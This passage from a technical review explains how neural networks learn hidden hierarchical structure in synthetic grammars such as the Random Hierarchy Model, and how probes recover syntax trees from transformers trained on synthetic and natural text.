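examples. The numerator counts the choices that produce the two tokens: v for the symbol at the shared node, m for its rule, and m on each of the two branches for every further step down.

For v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, this gives thresholds of about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar, and the loss fell in steps at roughly these training set sizes as the networks used more of the context. Even the largest threshold is far below the 67 million strings the grammar can generate, which a learner that only tabulated contexts would have to see. Convolutional networks became invariant to the choice of rule at the same training set sizes as the steps in the loss, starting with the lower levels.

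The denominator in the formula matters when m reaches its maximum of v^(s−1), because every string is then equally likely and the tokens are uncorrelated. Whether a network comes to represent the hierarchy can then depend entirely on what it has to predict. In the grammar with 16.8 million strings, where m is at this maximum, a classifier can learn the whole hierarchy from about 4,096 labelled examples, but a next-token predictor can learn none of it, however many examples it sees.

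Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, tracked the final layer of transformers during training on the same kind of task. They compared how much the layer's activations changed when they replaced a hidden symbol and when they kept the symbol but redrew the rule beneath it. Early in training, the layer responded to little except the token just before the missing one. It then became sensitive to hidden symbols at successively higher levels. At each stage, redrawing the rule also changed the activations for a while, but this effect later mostly disappeared. Replacing the symbol continued to change them, so the layer had not simply discarded the tokens.

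The same researchers found that architecture changes how fast the amount of data needed grows with the level of the hidden symbols. A transformer trained to predict only the last token has to detect each long-range correlation between tokens separately. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so once it has learned the rules from the nearest group, it can also recognise the hidden symbols in distant groups, which correlate more strongly with the last token than the tokens beneath them do. Apart from a shared factor of 1/(1 − m/v^(s−1)), the predicted amount of data needed to infer hidden symbols up to level k is v m^(2k−1) for the transformer and v m^(k+1) for the convolutional network. The table gives the predictions, with that factor included, for a grammar they tested with v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4.

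| Highest hidden level inferred | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 4 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The measured losses fell at the predicted rates for both the convolutional network and the transformer. To find out why the convolutional network's loss fell faster, the researchers trained a third network that also reads neighbouring tokens in groups but has separate weights at each position. Its loss fell as fast as the convolutional network's for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate. Sharing weights across positions therefore explains most of the convolutional network's advantage.

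### Trees of varying shape

In the basic RHM, a token's position always determines which group it belongs to, so the learner avoids one of the main difficulties of language. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies a version in which each hidden symbol has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three, so strings have between 2^L and 3^L tokens. The learner therefore has to find the boundaries between groups and resolve ambiguities like the one in the extended toy grammar.

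Parley and colleagues proposed a clustering algorithm that learns such a grammar from strings and their root labels:

1. For every pair and triple of neighbouring tokens, measure how its frequency varies with the label, averaged over all positions in the string.
2. Keep the pairs that vary strongly, and sort them into v clusters according to the labels they favour. With a large vocabulary, these are the pairs that two-symbol rules produce, since tokens that are neighbours by accident have a much weaker connection to the label. Each cluster stands for one hidden symbol.
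3. Correct the triples. Some correlate with the label only because they contain a genuine pair, so subtract the contribution of the pairs inside them. Then assign each triple that still has a clear signal to the cluster it matches best.
4. Use the inferred rules to mark every stretch of tokens that could have come from each hidden symbol, and repeat the procedure with neighbouring stretches in place of neighbouring tokens.

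The last step also marks stretches that fit a rule by coincidence. Parley and colleagues proved that these false candidates become negligible as the vocabulary grows, and that the algorithm then recovers all the rules, apart from the names of the hidden symbols, if it has exact statistics. They also calculated how many examples are enough to estimate the statistics:

P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

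where p₂ is the probability that a symbol uses a two-symbol rule. The three-symbol rules at the bottom are the hardest to learn because there are so many of them. The label's influence reaches them most clearly through branches that use two-symbol rules all the way down to the last step. Such branches become rarer with depth, which is where the first factor comes from.

This formula is a conjecture for trained networks, but the experiments support it. When L = 3 and a quarter of possible pairs and triples are grammatical, it predicts that the amount of training data needed grows as v⁵. The learning curves of convolutional networks with different vocabularies coincided once the researchers rescaled them by this prediction. In sparser grammars, where the formula predicts v² growth, transformers followed it too. When the researchers made so many combinations grammatical that whole strings became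 ambiguous, the convolutional networks' loss levelled off at the best value any classifier could reach.

Parley and colleagues argue that such performance implies parsing, because strategies that do not rebuild the tree would need exponentially more data. The inference is reasonable, but it rests partly on the failures of shallow and lazy networks on fixed trees. A match in the amount of data is also indirect evidence about internals, because networks that need the same number of examples could store the candidate stretches in different ways. Finding out how they store them requires probing across layers.

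### Predicting one's own latent variables

When a network is trained to predict labels or tokens, the data it needs grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy, because some part of the hierarchy is always far from the target. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) showed that this growth stops if the network instead predicts its own latents, moving to higher levels of the hierarchy as it learns.

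Their algorithm uses a group of s tokens to predict a token in a "cousin" group, which has the same grandparent but a different parent. Groups with the same parent symbol give the same predictions, so the algorithm clusters groups by their predictions and replaces each with the name of its cluster. It then repeats the process on the cluster names, predicting one level-2 symbol from a group of others, and so on up the hierarchy. Korchinski and colleagues proved that, because three rules separate a group from its target at every level, about v m³ examples are enough to recover every level below the root, whatever the depth. This count ignores logarithmic factors and requires that the hidden symbols lead to sufficiently different predictions. The algorithm cannot recover the root because, as noted earlier, the root cannot be inferred from the strings alone.

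The next table compares the leading terms for v = n_c = 16 and m = 4.

| What the network predicts | Examples needed | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | n_c m^L | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Tokens | v m^(L+1) | 16,384 | 4,194,304 |
| Its own latent variables | v m³ | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The figure for tokens matches the rate for convolutional networks in the previous comparison, which was the lower data requirement, although Korchinski and colleagues measured it in transformers. Their transformers filled in tokens masked at random positions instead of only the last one. This probably gave them nearby clues throughout the string, and so some of the benefit that convolutional networks get from shared weights.

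Neural networks can also learn from the smaller number of examples. Korchinski and colleagues built a stack of small modules that predict and cluster their own outputs, and trained it by gradient descent. The number of examples it needed grew as m to the power 2.9 and did not change between L = 3 and L = 7. Blocking gradients between the modules, so that each learned only from its own errors, did not change this growth with m.

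They also tested data2vec, an existing training method that was not designed for grammars. A "student" network receives an input with some tokens masked and predicts the internal activations of a "teacher" network that receives the whole input. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. On RHM data with L = 4, the number of training examples needed grew as m to the power 2.8, compared with a predicted power of 5 for token prediction. Activations in the network's third block also became similar for synonyms at all three levels below the root, and the curves for different values of m coincided when the researchers rescaled the training-set size by v m³.

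Korchinski and colleagues explain this as the same clustering process. Once the student represents level-2 symbols, the next update of the teacher adds them to the target, and the student can use them to find level-3 symbols. This explanation requires the teacher's activations to contain the learned symbols in linear form, which they checked. It also requires gradient descent to pick up any correlation large enough to detect, which earlier RHM experiments support but nobody has proved for deep networks in general.

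### What the model leaves out

The RHM gives all m rules of a symbol the same probability, whereas in natural language some words and constructions are far more common than others. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the stepwise decay of correlations in their model to these equal probabilities, the fixed tree and the unambiguous rules. A language model trained on real text could therefore be learning one level after another even if its loss falls smoothly. The RHM also applies its rules without error, and Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding errors in future work.

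RHMs also lack recursion. A noun phrase in English can contain another noun phrase, but each level of an RHM has its own vocabulary, so a symbol can never appear inside another symbol of the same kind. The version with varying trees has the same restriction and places every token at the same depth. Parley and colleagues name recursive rules as an important next step, along with grammars that link words directly or attach attributes to symbols. All these models are also context-free. Cagnetta and Wyart note that context-free grammars can describe most syntactic forms in natural languages, but not all.

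The assumption that rules are random may be the hardest to check in natural data. Random rules give each hidden symbol a statistical profile that a learner can detect from the symbol's parts, and the networks' success depends on that profile. Natural data might have such profiles at some levels of its hierarchy but not at others.

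## Where transformers trained on synthetic grammars keep the hidden tree

The amount of training data a network needs can suggest that it recovers hidden symbols, but doesn't show where it represents them. A transformer has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so a symbol could be readable at some positions and layers but not others. To find where symbols are readable, researchers probe transformers they have trained on synthetic grammars.

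### Hidden symbols at the ends of their spans

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars that are hard to parse. The hardest has seven levels, with one root symbol and only three symbols at each level below it. Each hidden symbol has three or four rules, which produce two or three symbols on the next level down. Because there are so few symbols, many runs of tokens fit a rule by coincidence. Half of the strings are longer than 247 tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to predict the next token. The training data contained 4.9 billion tokens and no hidden symbols.

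The first probe tests whether the hidden symbol above every token can be recovered at every level. It is linear in the last layer's activations, but it uses the whole string, including the tokens to the right. It needs those later tokens because a token near the start of a span often comes before the evidence for its parent. In the toy grammar, for example, a string that begins with `a` could begin with an A or a B. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the hardest grammar, in percent.

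| Level | GPT-2, relative positions | GPT-2, fixed attention | DeBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |

The first column shows results for a version of GPT-2 whose attention depends on the distance between tokens. The original GPT-2, which uses each token's absolute position instead, did about as well at the lower levels but reached only 85.9% at level 6. DeBERTa is a masked model of the same size.

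A network with random weights sets a high baseline near the root, probably because many symbols there can be guessed from position alone. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example grammar, three of the four equally likely root rules begin with the same symbol, so guessing that symbol for the opening tokens is right three times out of four. The trained network's lead over the random one, about 50 points at level 4 and 25 points at level 6, is therefore more informative than its raw accuracy.

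A second probe reads only one position, or that position and its immediate neighbours. At the last token of a span, it recovers the symbol above the span almost perfectly. GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens, so the last token is the first position where it has access to the whole span. In the toy string `a b d b`, the equivalent would be a record of A at the second token and B at the fourth.

Allen-Zhu and Li also probed every layer and found that symbols closer to the root become decodable only in deeper layers. These symbols also become decodable later in training. After 2,500 steps, probes on the original GPT-2 recovered 99.5% of level-2 symbols and 84.2% of level-3 symbols, but at levels 5 and 6 they did no better than probes on random weights. By 50,000 steps, accuracy at those two levels had risen to 84.4% and 80.5%.

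A transformer may represent the lowest hidden symbols without using any layers. In one variant, the grammar produces word classes, and each class then produces one of many words, as "noun" might produce "park". The trained model gave words from the same class similar embeddings, so information about the class was already present before the first layer.

### Does the attention pattern reveal a parsing algorithm?

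Dynamic programming methods store the answers to small problems and combine them into answers to larger ones. The inside-outside algorithm is one example. Suppose one constituent ends at token i and the next runs from token i+1 to token j. A network that records each symbol at the end of its span has to read position i from position j to merge the two constituents.

Allen-Zhu and Li found roughly this pattern. They first subtracted the average attention for each distance between tokens, since nearby tokens attract attention regardless of the grammar. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring spans. They concluded that the model computes something like dynamic programming, but they could not identify which version because exponentially many orders of calculation can produce the same results.

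Their fixed-attention model weakens this argument. Each attention head averages over a window of set length, such as the previous 3 or 255 tokens, so it cannot selectively attend to the ends of spans. Probes still recovered the hidden symbols from it just as well. Its next-token probabilities also diverged less from the true ones than the original GPT-2's did (0.0011 against 0.0046, where 0 is a perfect match), though the network was somewhat wider. The version with relative positions did better still, at 0.0004. Attention that responds to span ends may therefore improve prediction, but a transformer can represent the tree without it.

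### Masked models that read in both directions

A masked model can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so it can represent a span at positions before the span ends. Zhao and colleagues trained masked models on text from their grammar of English. The text has English syntax but no coherent meaning. In real sentences, words that are related in meaning are often grouped together in the tree, so a probe could predict the tree partly from meaning. Training on this text rules that out.

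For each token, Zhao and colleagues' probe predicts which of two tree nodes is deeper, and by how much. One is the lowest node that joins the token to its left neighbour, and the other is the lowest node that joins it to its right neighbour. The probe's input is the token's vector and the vector of a marker at the start or end of the string. These predictions are enough to build a tree, which the researchers scored by how well its constituents matched the true ones.

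A linear probe on the best layer scored 63 for a one-layer model, 70 for three layers, and 71 for both six and twelve. Exact inside-outside scored 82, and the starting vectors scored below 41. The construction described earlier would need about 50 layers to run exact inside-outside on an average sentence, so a three-layer model that comes this close to the exact score must be using some approximation.

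Probe accuracy on the 12-layer model also changed little after the first few layers. On treebank sentences, the linear probe got 61% of its comparisons right from the starting vectors, 76% after the first layer and 80% after the third, and no later layer improved on that by even one point. As a check, Zhao and colleagues trained the same probe to predict labels they had assigned to words at random. With the starting vectors, it did better on these labels than on the real task (76% against 61%), but at layer 9 it did much worse (60% against 80%). The deeper layers therefore contain syntactic information that the probe could not have memorised word by word.

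This probe assesses the whole tree at once, so it cannot show whether small constituents appear in earlier layers than large ones. Another experiment separates constituents by size, but only at the last layer. Probes used the vectors at a span's first and last words to predict the probability that the span is a constituent, as computed by the inside-outside algorithm. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the computed probabilities for two-word spans but only 0.51 for ten-word spans. A probe with 16 hidden units reached 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. The model seems to hold a good deal of information about long constituents in a form that a linear probe mostly misses.

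Garnier-Brun and colleagues directly tested the order in which the tree's levels appear across a model's layers. Their strings have 16 tokens and a fixed binary tree, with four symbols, the same rules at every level, and some rules much more likely than others. They trained a masked model with four layers and one attention head per layer. At each layer, they measured how well a probe could predict a token's ancestors from that token's vector alone. After the first layer, the probe did well on the parent, at level 2, and worse on everything above it. Each further layer let the probe recover one more level, up to the root at level 5 after the fourth layer. Because attention runs in both directions, this held for tokens throughout the string, not only at the ends of spans.

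The probe had a hidden layer of 64 units, so it might have worked out the ancestors by itself. Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested this using an adjustable filter on their data. The filter draws the symbols at a chosen level independently of each other, given the root, while keeping each symbol's own probability the same. This removes the correlations that the higher rules would create. They trained one model on data filtered at level 3, then probed it on strings from the full grammar. The probe accurately recovered levels 2 and 3 but nothing higher. Since the kind of probe, the kind of string and the model design were the same as before, recovering the higher symbols from the original model must depend on what that model had learned.

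A smaller doubt is that a probe with a hidden layer can compute a parent symbol even if the network has not, provided attention has already brought the parent's two children together in one vector. The probe could therefore detect the parent one layer too early, and a linear probe would give clearer evidence.

The models' outputs also support the view that they approximate belief propagation. The model's probabilities for a masked token closely matched the exact ones computed by belief propagation, although it was trained only on single correct answers. The match was looser but still strong on strings of random tokens, which look very different from the training data. A network that had only memorised common patterns would have been unlikely to match the algorithm on those strings.

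### Plateaus in the loss and the symbols behind them

Parley connects what a network represents to how well it predicts. The experiment uses the grammar introduced earlier, in which each hidden symbol produces either two or three others. Each symbol has two rules that produce pairs and 16 that produce triples, and the grammar applies three steps of rules, which puts the root at level 4. Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict only the last token of each string. Some trained on strings from trees of every shape, and others only on strings from the tree in which every symbol produces a triple. All were tested on strings from the all-triple tree, which are 27 tokens long and make up about one in 8,000 of the varied training strings.

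The loss fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. Parley calculated the loss at each plateau from the grammar, then probed the network for the hidden symbol a predictor would need to reach it. The table gives the approximate plateaus for training on varied trees and shows when Parley copied the network during training for probing.

| Stage | Training steps | Loss (nats) | Symbol newly decodable | Probed at |
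|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | 1.21 | none of the three | – |
| 1b | 16,384 | 0.69 | level 2, above tokens 22–24 | token 24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 0.35 | level 2, above tokens 19–21 | token 21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | 0.26 | level 3, above tokens 1–9 | token 9 |

At stage 1a, the network uses only the two tokens before the missing one. It cannot distinguish cases where the last three tokens form a triple from cases where the last two form a pair and the token before them belongs to something else, so its predictions give weight to both kinds of rule.

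To reach stage 1b, the model has to identify tokens 22 to 24 as a complete triple. The final group must then begin at token 25, so it is also a triple, and the pair rules no longer apply. The improvement comes entirely from locating the start of the group. Parley notes that the identity of this one neighbouring symbol does not reduce the number of possible last tokens.

At stage 2, the symbol above tokens 19 to 21 also becomes available. The final group shares a parent with the two groups before it, so the two known symbols limit which rule the parent could have used, and hence which symbol is above the final group. Stage 3 repeats this reasoning one level up, where the symbol above the first nine tokens helps to determine the symbol above the last nine.

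The match between plateaus and symbols is good evidence because the theory specified in advance which symbol each drop would require. It is still a correlation, because Parley did not replace a symbol inside the network to see whether the prediction changed.

### Three, six and twelve layers

To see how the prediction develops, Parley trained a new linear readout of the last token after each layer, always at the final position. This measures how well the network could already predict without its remaining layers.

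On fixed trees, the readout after the first layer of a three-layer transformer achieved the best loss possible for a predictor that uses only the lowest rules. After the second layer, it did as well as a predictor that also uses the rules above those, and after the third, it reached the optimal loss.

Training on varied trees produced a different arrangement. In both the six-layer and twelve-layer transformers, the level-3 symbol above the first nine tokens was decodable by the middle of the network, but the prediction kept improving through the second half. The prediction also took more layers to settle at stage 3 than at stage 2, and at the earliest stages only the first few layers contributed. Parley interprets the first half of the network as the upward, inside pass and the second half as the downward, outside pass. Tests on strings with other tree shapes gave roughly the same results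 across layers.

Three-layer transformers still failed on varied trees even after Parley widened them to about as many parameters as the six-layer model and trained them for about ten million steps. Six layers were enough, and twelve gave almost the same learning curves.

Parley attributes the different arrangements to tree shape, but the networks being compared also differ in depth. The network trained on fixed trees had three layers, while the successful ones trained on varied trees had six or twelve. A six-layer network trained on fixed trees might also have its most abstract symbol in the middle, because it has layers to spare. The three-layer network's failure on varied trees shows that they require more computation, but it doesn't show whether tree shape or spare layers determine how a successful network arranges its work. Tree shape is the more likely explanation, because Doshi and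 colleagues found one scheme or the other depending on the training data.

### How much the training objective matters

DeBERTa's accuracy at level 6 was 77.5%, against 93.5% for the better GPT-2, which suggests that masked training makes a network less likely to represent the top of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that a masked model can usually fill a gap by matching patterns in about 20 surrounding tokens, without parsing the whole string. DeBERTa also did not keep high-level symbols at the ends of their spans.

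Masked training does not always leave out the upper levels of the tree. On the easiest grammar in the same family, DeBERTa's level-6 accuracy was 99.9%. The masked model of Garnier-Brun and colleagues represented every level up to the root, but its strings were only 16 tokens long, so the whole tree was local context. Masked training probably leaves out the upper levels only when strings are long and ambiguous enough to make those levels hard to learn, while nearby tokens still determine most of the masked ones.

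In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) reports a different effect of the training objective. Liu trained causal transformers, which attend only to earlier tokens, and masked transformers on the Random Hierarchy Model. Liu concluded that causal models do their compositional work in early layers and masked models do it in late layers, with comparable performance. Liu scored each of six layers by how much its attention varied with the relationship between tokens in the tree. In the hardest test, the models had to apply familiar rules to strings in which the rules had different frequencies. Both models' highest score was 0.51, in the first layer of the causal model and the last layer of the masked one.

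Liu also uses the two scores of 0.51 as evidence of comparable performance, but they measure attention, not correct answers, and they don't show where the models represent the hidden symbols. In the basic Random Hierarchy Model, the positions of two tokens determine how they are related in the tree, so a head that attends purely by position could get a high score. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance to avoid a similar problem. The pattern in the causal models is also less consistent. When the models had to combine familiar rules in new ways without a change in frequencies, the second layer scored 0.49 and the first only 0.24. The masked models also had to classify the root symbol, so they differed from the causal ones in more than the direction of attention. Liu's results show that the two kinds of model distribute their attention differently, but not that they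 build the tree at different depths.

### Why a layer number does not identify a level

The cleanest one-to-one matches between the tree's levels and the network's layers come from networks that have exactly as many layers as the tree has rule steps and are trained on trees of a single shape. The four-layer model of Garnier-Brun and colleagues and Parley's three-layer model both fit this description. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* also reports that the information a parser would use emerges layer by layer, though Parley points out that its experiments used a fixed tree. Even under such favourable conditions the match can be imperfect, as Cagnetta and Acevedo found in the upper layers of their transformer.

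A network does not need one layer per level of the tree. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers to classify the root of trees generated in four steps, three-layer models did almost as well as four-layer ones, and only the one-layer model needed far more data. Each transformer layer contains an attention step and a small feedforward network, so it can sometimes handle more than one step of rules.

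Spare layers make the correspondence even harder to predict, because networks use them in different ways. In the models that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained on heavily filtered data, most surplus layers spread their attention almost evenly and seemed to do little. In the 12-layer model of Zhao and colleagues, the probe's results barely improved after the third layer. Parley's 12-layer model spread its computation out, so that accuracy for the level-3 symbol levelled off around the sixth layer, compared with the third for the same symbol and grammar in the six-layer model.

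The order in which the tree's levels appear across layers is more reliable than the exact layer where each level appears. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a causal model on varied trees, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a masked model on fixed ones. Both found lower symbols in earlier layers than the symbols above them. Someone who finds a variable halfway through an unfamiliar network can therefore reasonably expect its parts to be readable in earlier layers, but can't infer its level from the layer number. Later layers are also not always more abstract, because on varied trees the last layers of a next-token predictor move back down the tree towards a single token.

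## Syntax trees recovered from models trained on natural text

Researchers who look for hierarchy in models trained on natural text check against linguists' syntax trees, because the text has no known hidden symbols to use for comparison.

### Two kinds of tree

A constituency tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Brackets can show the groups in "A cat walked to the park":

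```
[ [a cat] [walked [to [the park]]] ]
```

Each pair of brackets stands for a hidden node, such as the noun phrase "a cat", so a constituency tree looks much like the trees of a context-free grammar. A dependency tree has no hidden nodes. It links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and only the main verb has no head:

```
walked ─┬─ cat ── a
        └─ to ── park ── the
```

The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cat" is one link from "walked" and three from "park". A full list of distances is enough to rebuild the tree, because any two words at distance 1 are directly linked.

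*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the first probe for such distances, explains why the distances might matter to a language model with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the dependency tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

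Most probing studies of natural text use dependency trees. A match with a dependency tree can support the claim that a network's geometry mirrors a tree, but it can't show that the network represents phrases as latent variables, because a dependency tree contains no such variables.

### The structural probe

A model's word vectors also carry meaning, position and much else, so the raw distances between them need not follow the tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that keeps only the relevant part of each vector. If hᵢ is the vector for word i, the probe's squared distance between words i and j is

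```
d_B(i, j)²  =  ‖ B(h_i − h_j) ‖²
```

Training adjusts B to bring these numbers close to the tree distances d_T. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

```
(1/n²) · Σ | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |     summed over all i and j
```

added up over all the training sentences. The same B has to work for every sentence. To turn the distances into a tree, the researchers compute a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words without loops and with the smallest possible total distance.

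For example, a model might give the words "a", "cat" and "walked" the vectors (1, 0, 5), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 4). The table shows the squared distances between these vectors before and after two possible transformations.

| | Tree distance | Raw vectors | B drops the third number | B also halves the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a – cat | 1 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| cat – walked | 1 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| a – walked | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
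| Loss | | 7.1 | 1.3 | 0 |

For the raw vectors, the two shortest links are "a – walked" and "cat – walked", so the spanning tree wrongly attaches "a" to the verb. Dropping the third number gives the correct tree, although two of the three distances are still wrong. Halving the second number corrects those too. Because a probe can find the right links even when its distances are wrong, Hewitt and Manning report both the percentage of links that are correct and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

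They squared the distances because this worked considerably better in practice. Squaring also makes sense geometrically, because squared distances can match any tree exactly and ordinary distances can't always do so. If each link in a tree has its own direction, at right angles to the others, squared lengths add up along a path, as in the last column, where 1 + 1 = 2. Ordinary distances fail when three words share a head, for example. Each word is one step from the head and two steps from each of the others, and no set of points has those distances.

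Distances don't indicate which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe to estimate each word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. This probe transforms the word's vector so that the squared length of the result approximates the depth. The shallower word of a linked pair is the head.

### What BERT and ELMo scored

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier language model with recurrent layers, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. These are their main results.

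| Source of the distances | Correct links (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's starting vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo's starting vectors, untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

ELMo's starting vectors depend only on each word's spelling, so they contain no information about its place in the sentence. The probe's low score on them confirms that it cannot learn to parse from just any informative vector. An untrained recurrent layer adds information from the surrounding words, and this alone raises the score to almost 60%, mostly through trees that are close to a chain linking each word to the next. The trained ELMo layer is the same size and scores 17 points higher, so that difference must come from training.

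The probe also needs only a small part of the representation. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers. When predicting depth, the probe identified the sentence's root 90% of the time in layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 64% for the untrained layer.

### Other languages

English word order is fairly rigid, so a probe might do well on English by relying on typical positions. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) applied the structural probe to 11 languages, using a single 12-layer model trained on text in 104 languages. On average, the probe recovered 76.8% of the links in the syntax trees, compared with 52.9% for a copy of the model with random weights in its attention layers. Layers 7 and 8 gave the best results in every language.

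Chi and colleagues then trained the probe on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh. The average score was 70.4%, keeping about 70% of the advantage over the baselines. The model therefore seems to store syntax in a form partly shared across languages, though in Chinese the advantage fell from 22 points to 7. For some pairs of languages, they could not rule out that the transfer came from shared pieces of words.

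A test on French adjectives, which can come before or after the noun, gives better evidence that the probe does more than exploit word order. Probes trained only on languages that almost always put the adjective first still recovered 86% of the links between French nouns and the adjectives that follow them, slightly more than for adjectives that come before the noun.

Chi and colleagues also examined the direction from each dependent to its head after applying B. Although they had trained the probe only on distances, these directions formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object and combined words from different languages. The evidence is visual and comes from t-SNE, a plotting method that can make clusters look cleaner than they are. A simpler linear projection of the same data showed no clear pattern.

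### Does a non-linear probe find more?

Nothing guarantees that a model stores syntax in a form that a linear map can recover. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but replaced the squared distance with

```
2 − 2 · exp( −‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ² )
```

where σ sets the scale. This adds no parameters to B. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, it recovered more links in all six languages they tested, rising from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that the model encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They suggested that the new probe works well because its formula resembles the one that attention uses to compare words.

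The result does not support that conclusion. The new distance increases whenever ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ does, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances. For any given B, the linear and non-linear probes therefore produce the same tree. The improvement must come from training with the new formula, which yields a different B.

The formula also suggests why. The new distance cannot exceed 2, so the probe cannot match the distances between words far apart in the tree, and training concentrates on pairs that are close in the tree, which determine the links. Consistent with this, the new probe's rank correlation over all distances was lower than the linear probe's in three of the six languages, including English. The original loss trains a linear probe to fit every distance in the sentence, so the linear probe's score probably understates how many links a linear map could recover.

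### Reading the type of a relation from an angle

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distances between "cat", "chases" and "mouse", so distance alone cannot identify the subject. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that the direction between two linked words carries this information. Suppose that, after the transformation, "chases" is at (0, 0), subjects are at (1, 0) and objects are at (0, 1). Swapping "cat" and "mouse" leaves every distance unchanged but switches their directions from "chases".

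Their polar probe learns one matrix B for both distance and direction. For two linked words, let s = hᵢ − hⱼ be the difference between their vectors. The probe adds a second term to the structural loss, which compares pairs of links s and s′:

```
average of ( cos(Bs, Bs′) − t )²     t = 1 if the relations have the same type, otherwise 0
```

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore aligns all subject links with each other and makes them perpendicular to object links. To classify a new link, the probe compares it with the average direction for each type and picks the best match. The sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

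At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer next-token predictor, the polar probe got both the head and the type right for 62.9% of links. Across layers, the polar probe's score on this measure was about 90% higher than the structural probe's, but it was no better at finding which words are linked. Like the structural probe, it was most accurate when B had about 128 rows.

Part of the gain arises because the structural probe never received relation types during training. *Sort by Structure* (2022) describes a fairer comparison, DepProbe, a linear probe that uses one matrix for distances and another for labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the polar probe matches DepProbe's performance. Their result therefore adds little to the amount of syntax researchers can decode, but it shows that a single small space can hold both distances and relation types. When they trained the polar probe on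 a model with random weights, it distinguished relation types no better than chance, so B alone cannot create the pattern.

The older BERT-large scored 70.2% on the same measure, higher than both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which scored 60.6%. The newer models may score lower because, unlike BERT, they cannot attend to later words, rather than because they learned less syntax. Their vectors for early words can't include links that only become clear from later words.

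### When the structure appears in training

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the structural probe to follow three kinds of structure during training. Each needs its own definition of distance:

- For phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, it is the number of articulatory features that differ between two vowels.
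- For word meaning, it is the number of steps between two nouns in WordNet, a database that places "cat" under "feline" and "feline" under "carnivore".
- For syntax, it is the number of links in the dependency tree, as before.

For each of three trained models, the table gives the highest rank correlation between probe distances and these definitions in any layer. Wav2Vec 2.0 learns from recorded speech, and the other two learn from text.

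| Model | Phonemes | Word meaning | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (94 million parameters) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | – | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | – | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Syntax scores can overstate how much syntax a model represents, because a chain linking each word to the next already correlates with most dependency trees. In the English tests by Chi and colleagues, the chain scored 0.57 and the model with random attention layers scored 0.66. Orhan and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing speech models' distances with both the chain and the true tree. Models trained on French, music or environmental sounds also got fairly high syntax scores, but their distances matched the chain about as well as they matched the tree. The distances in English-trained models matched the tree better.

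In the speech model, phoneme structure appeared first, after about a billion words of audio, counting repetitions. Partial word-meaning structure came next and syntax last, each requiring roughly ten times as much training data as the stage before. Children hear only about ten million words in their first year.

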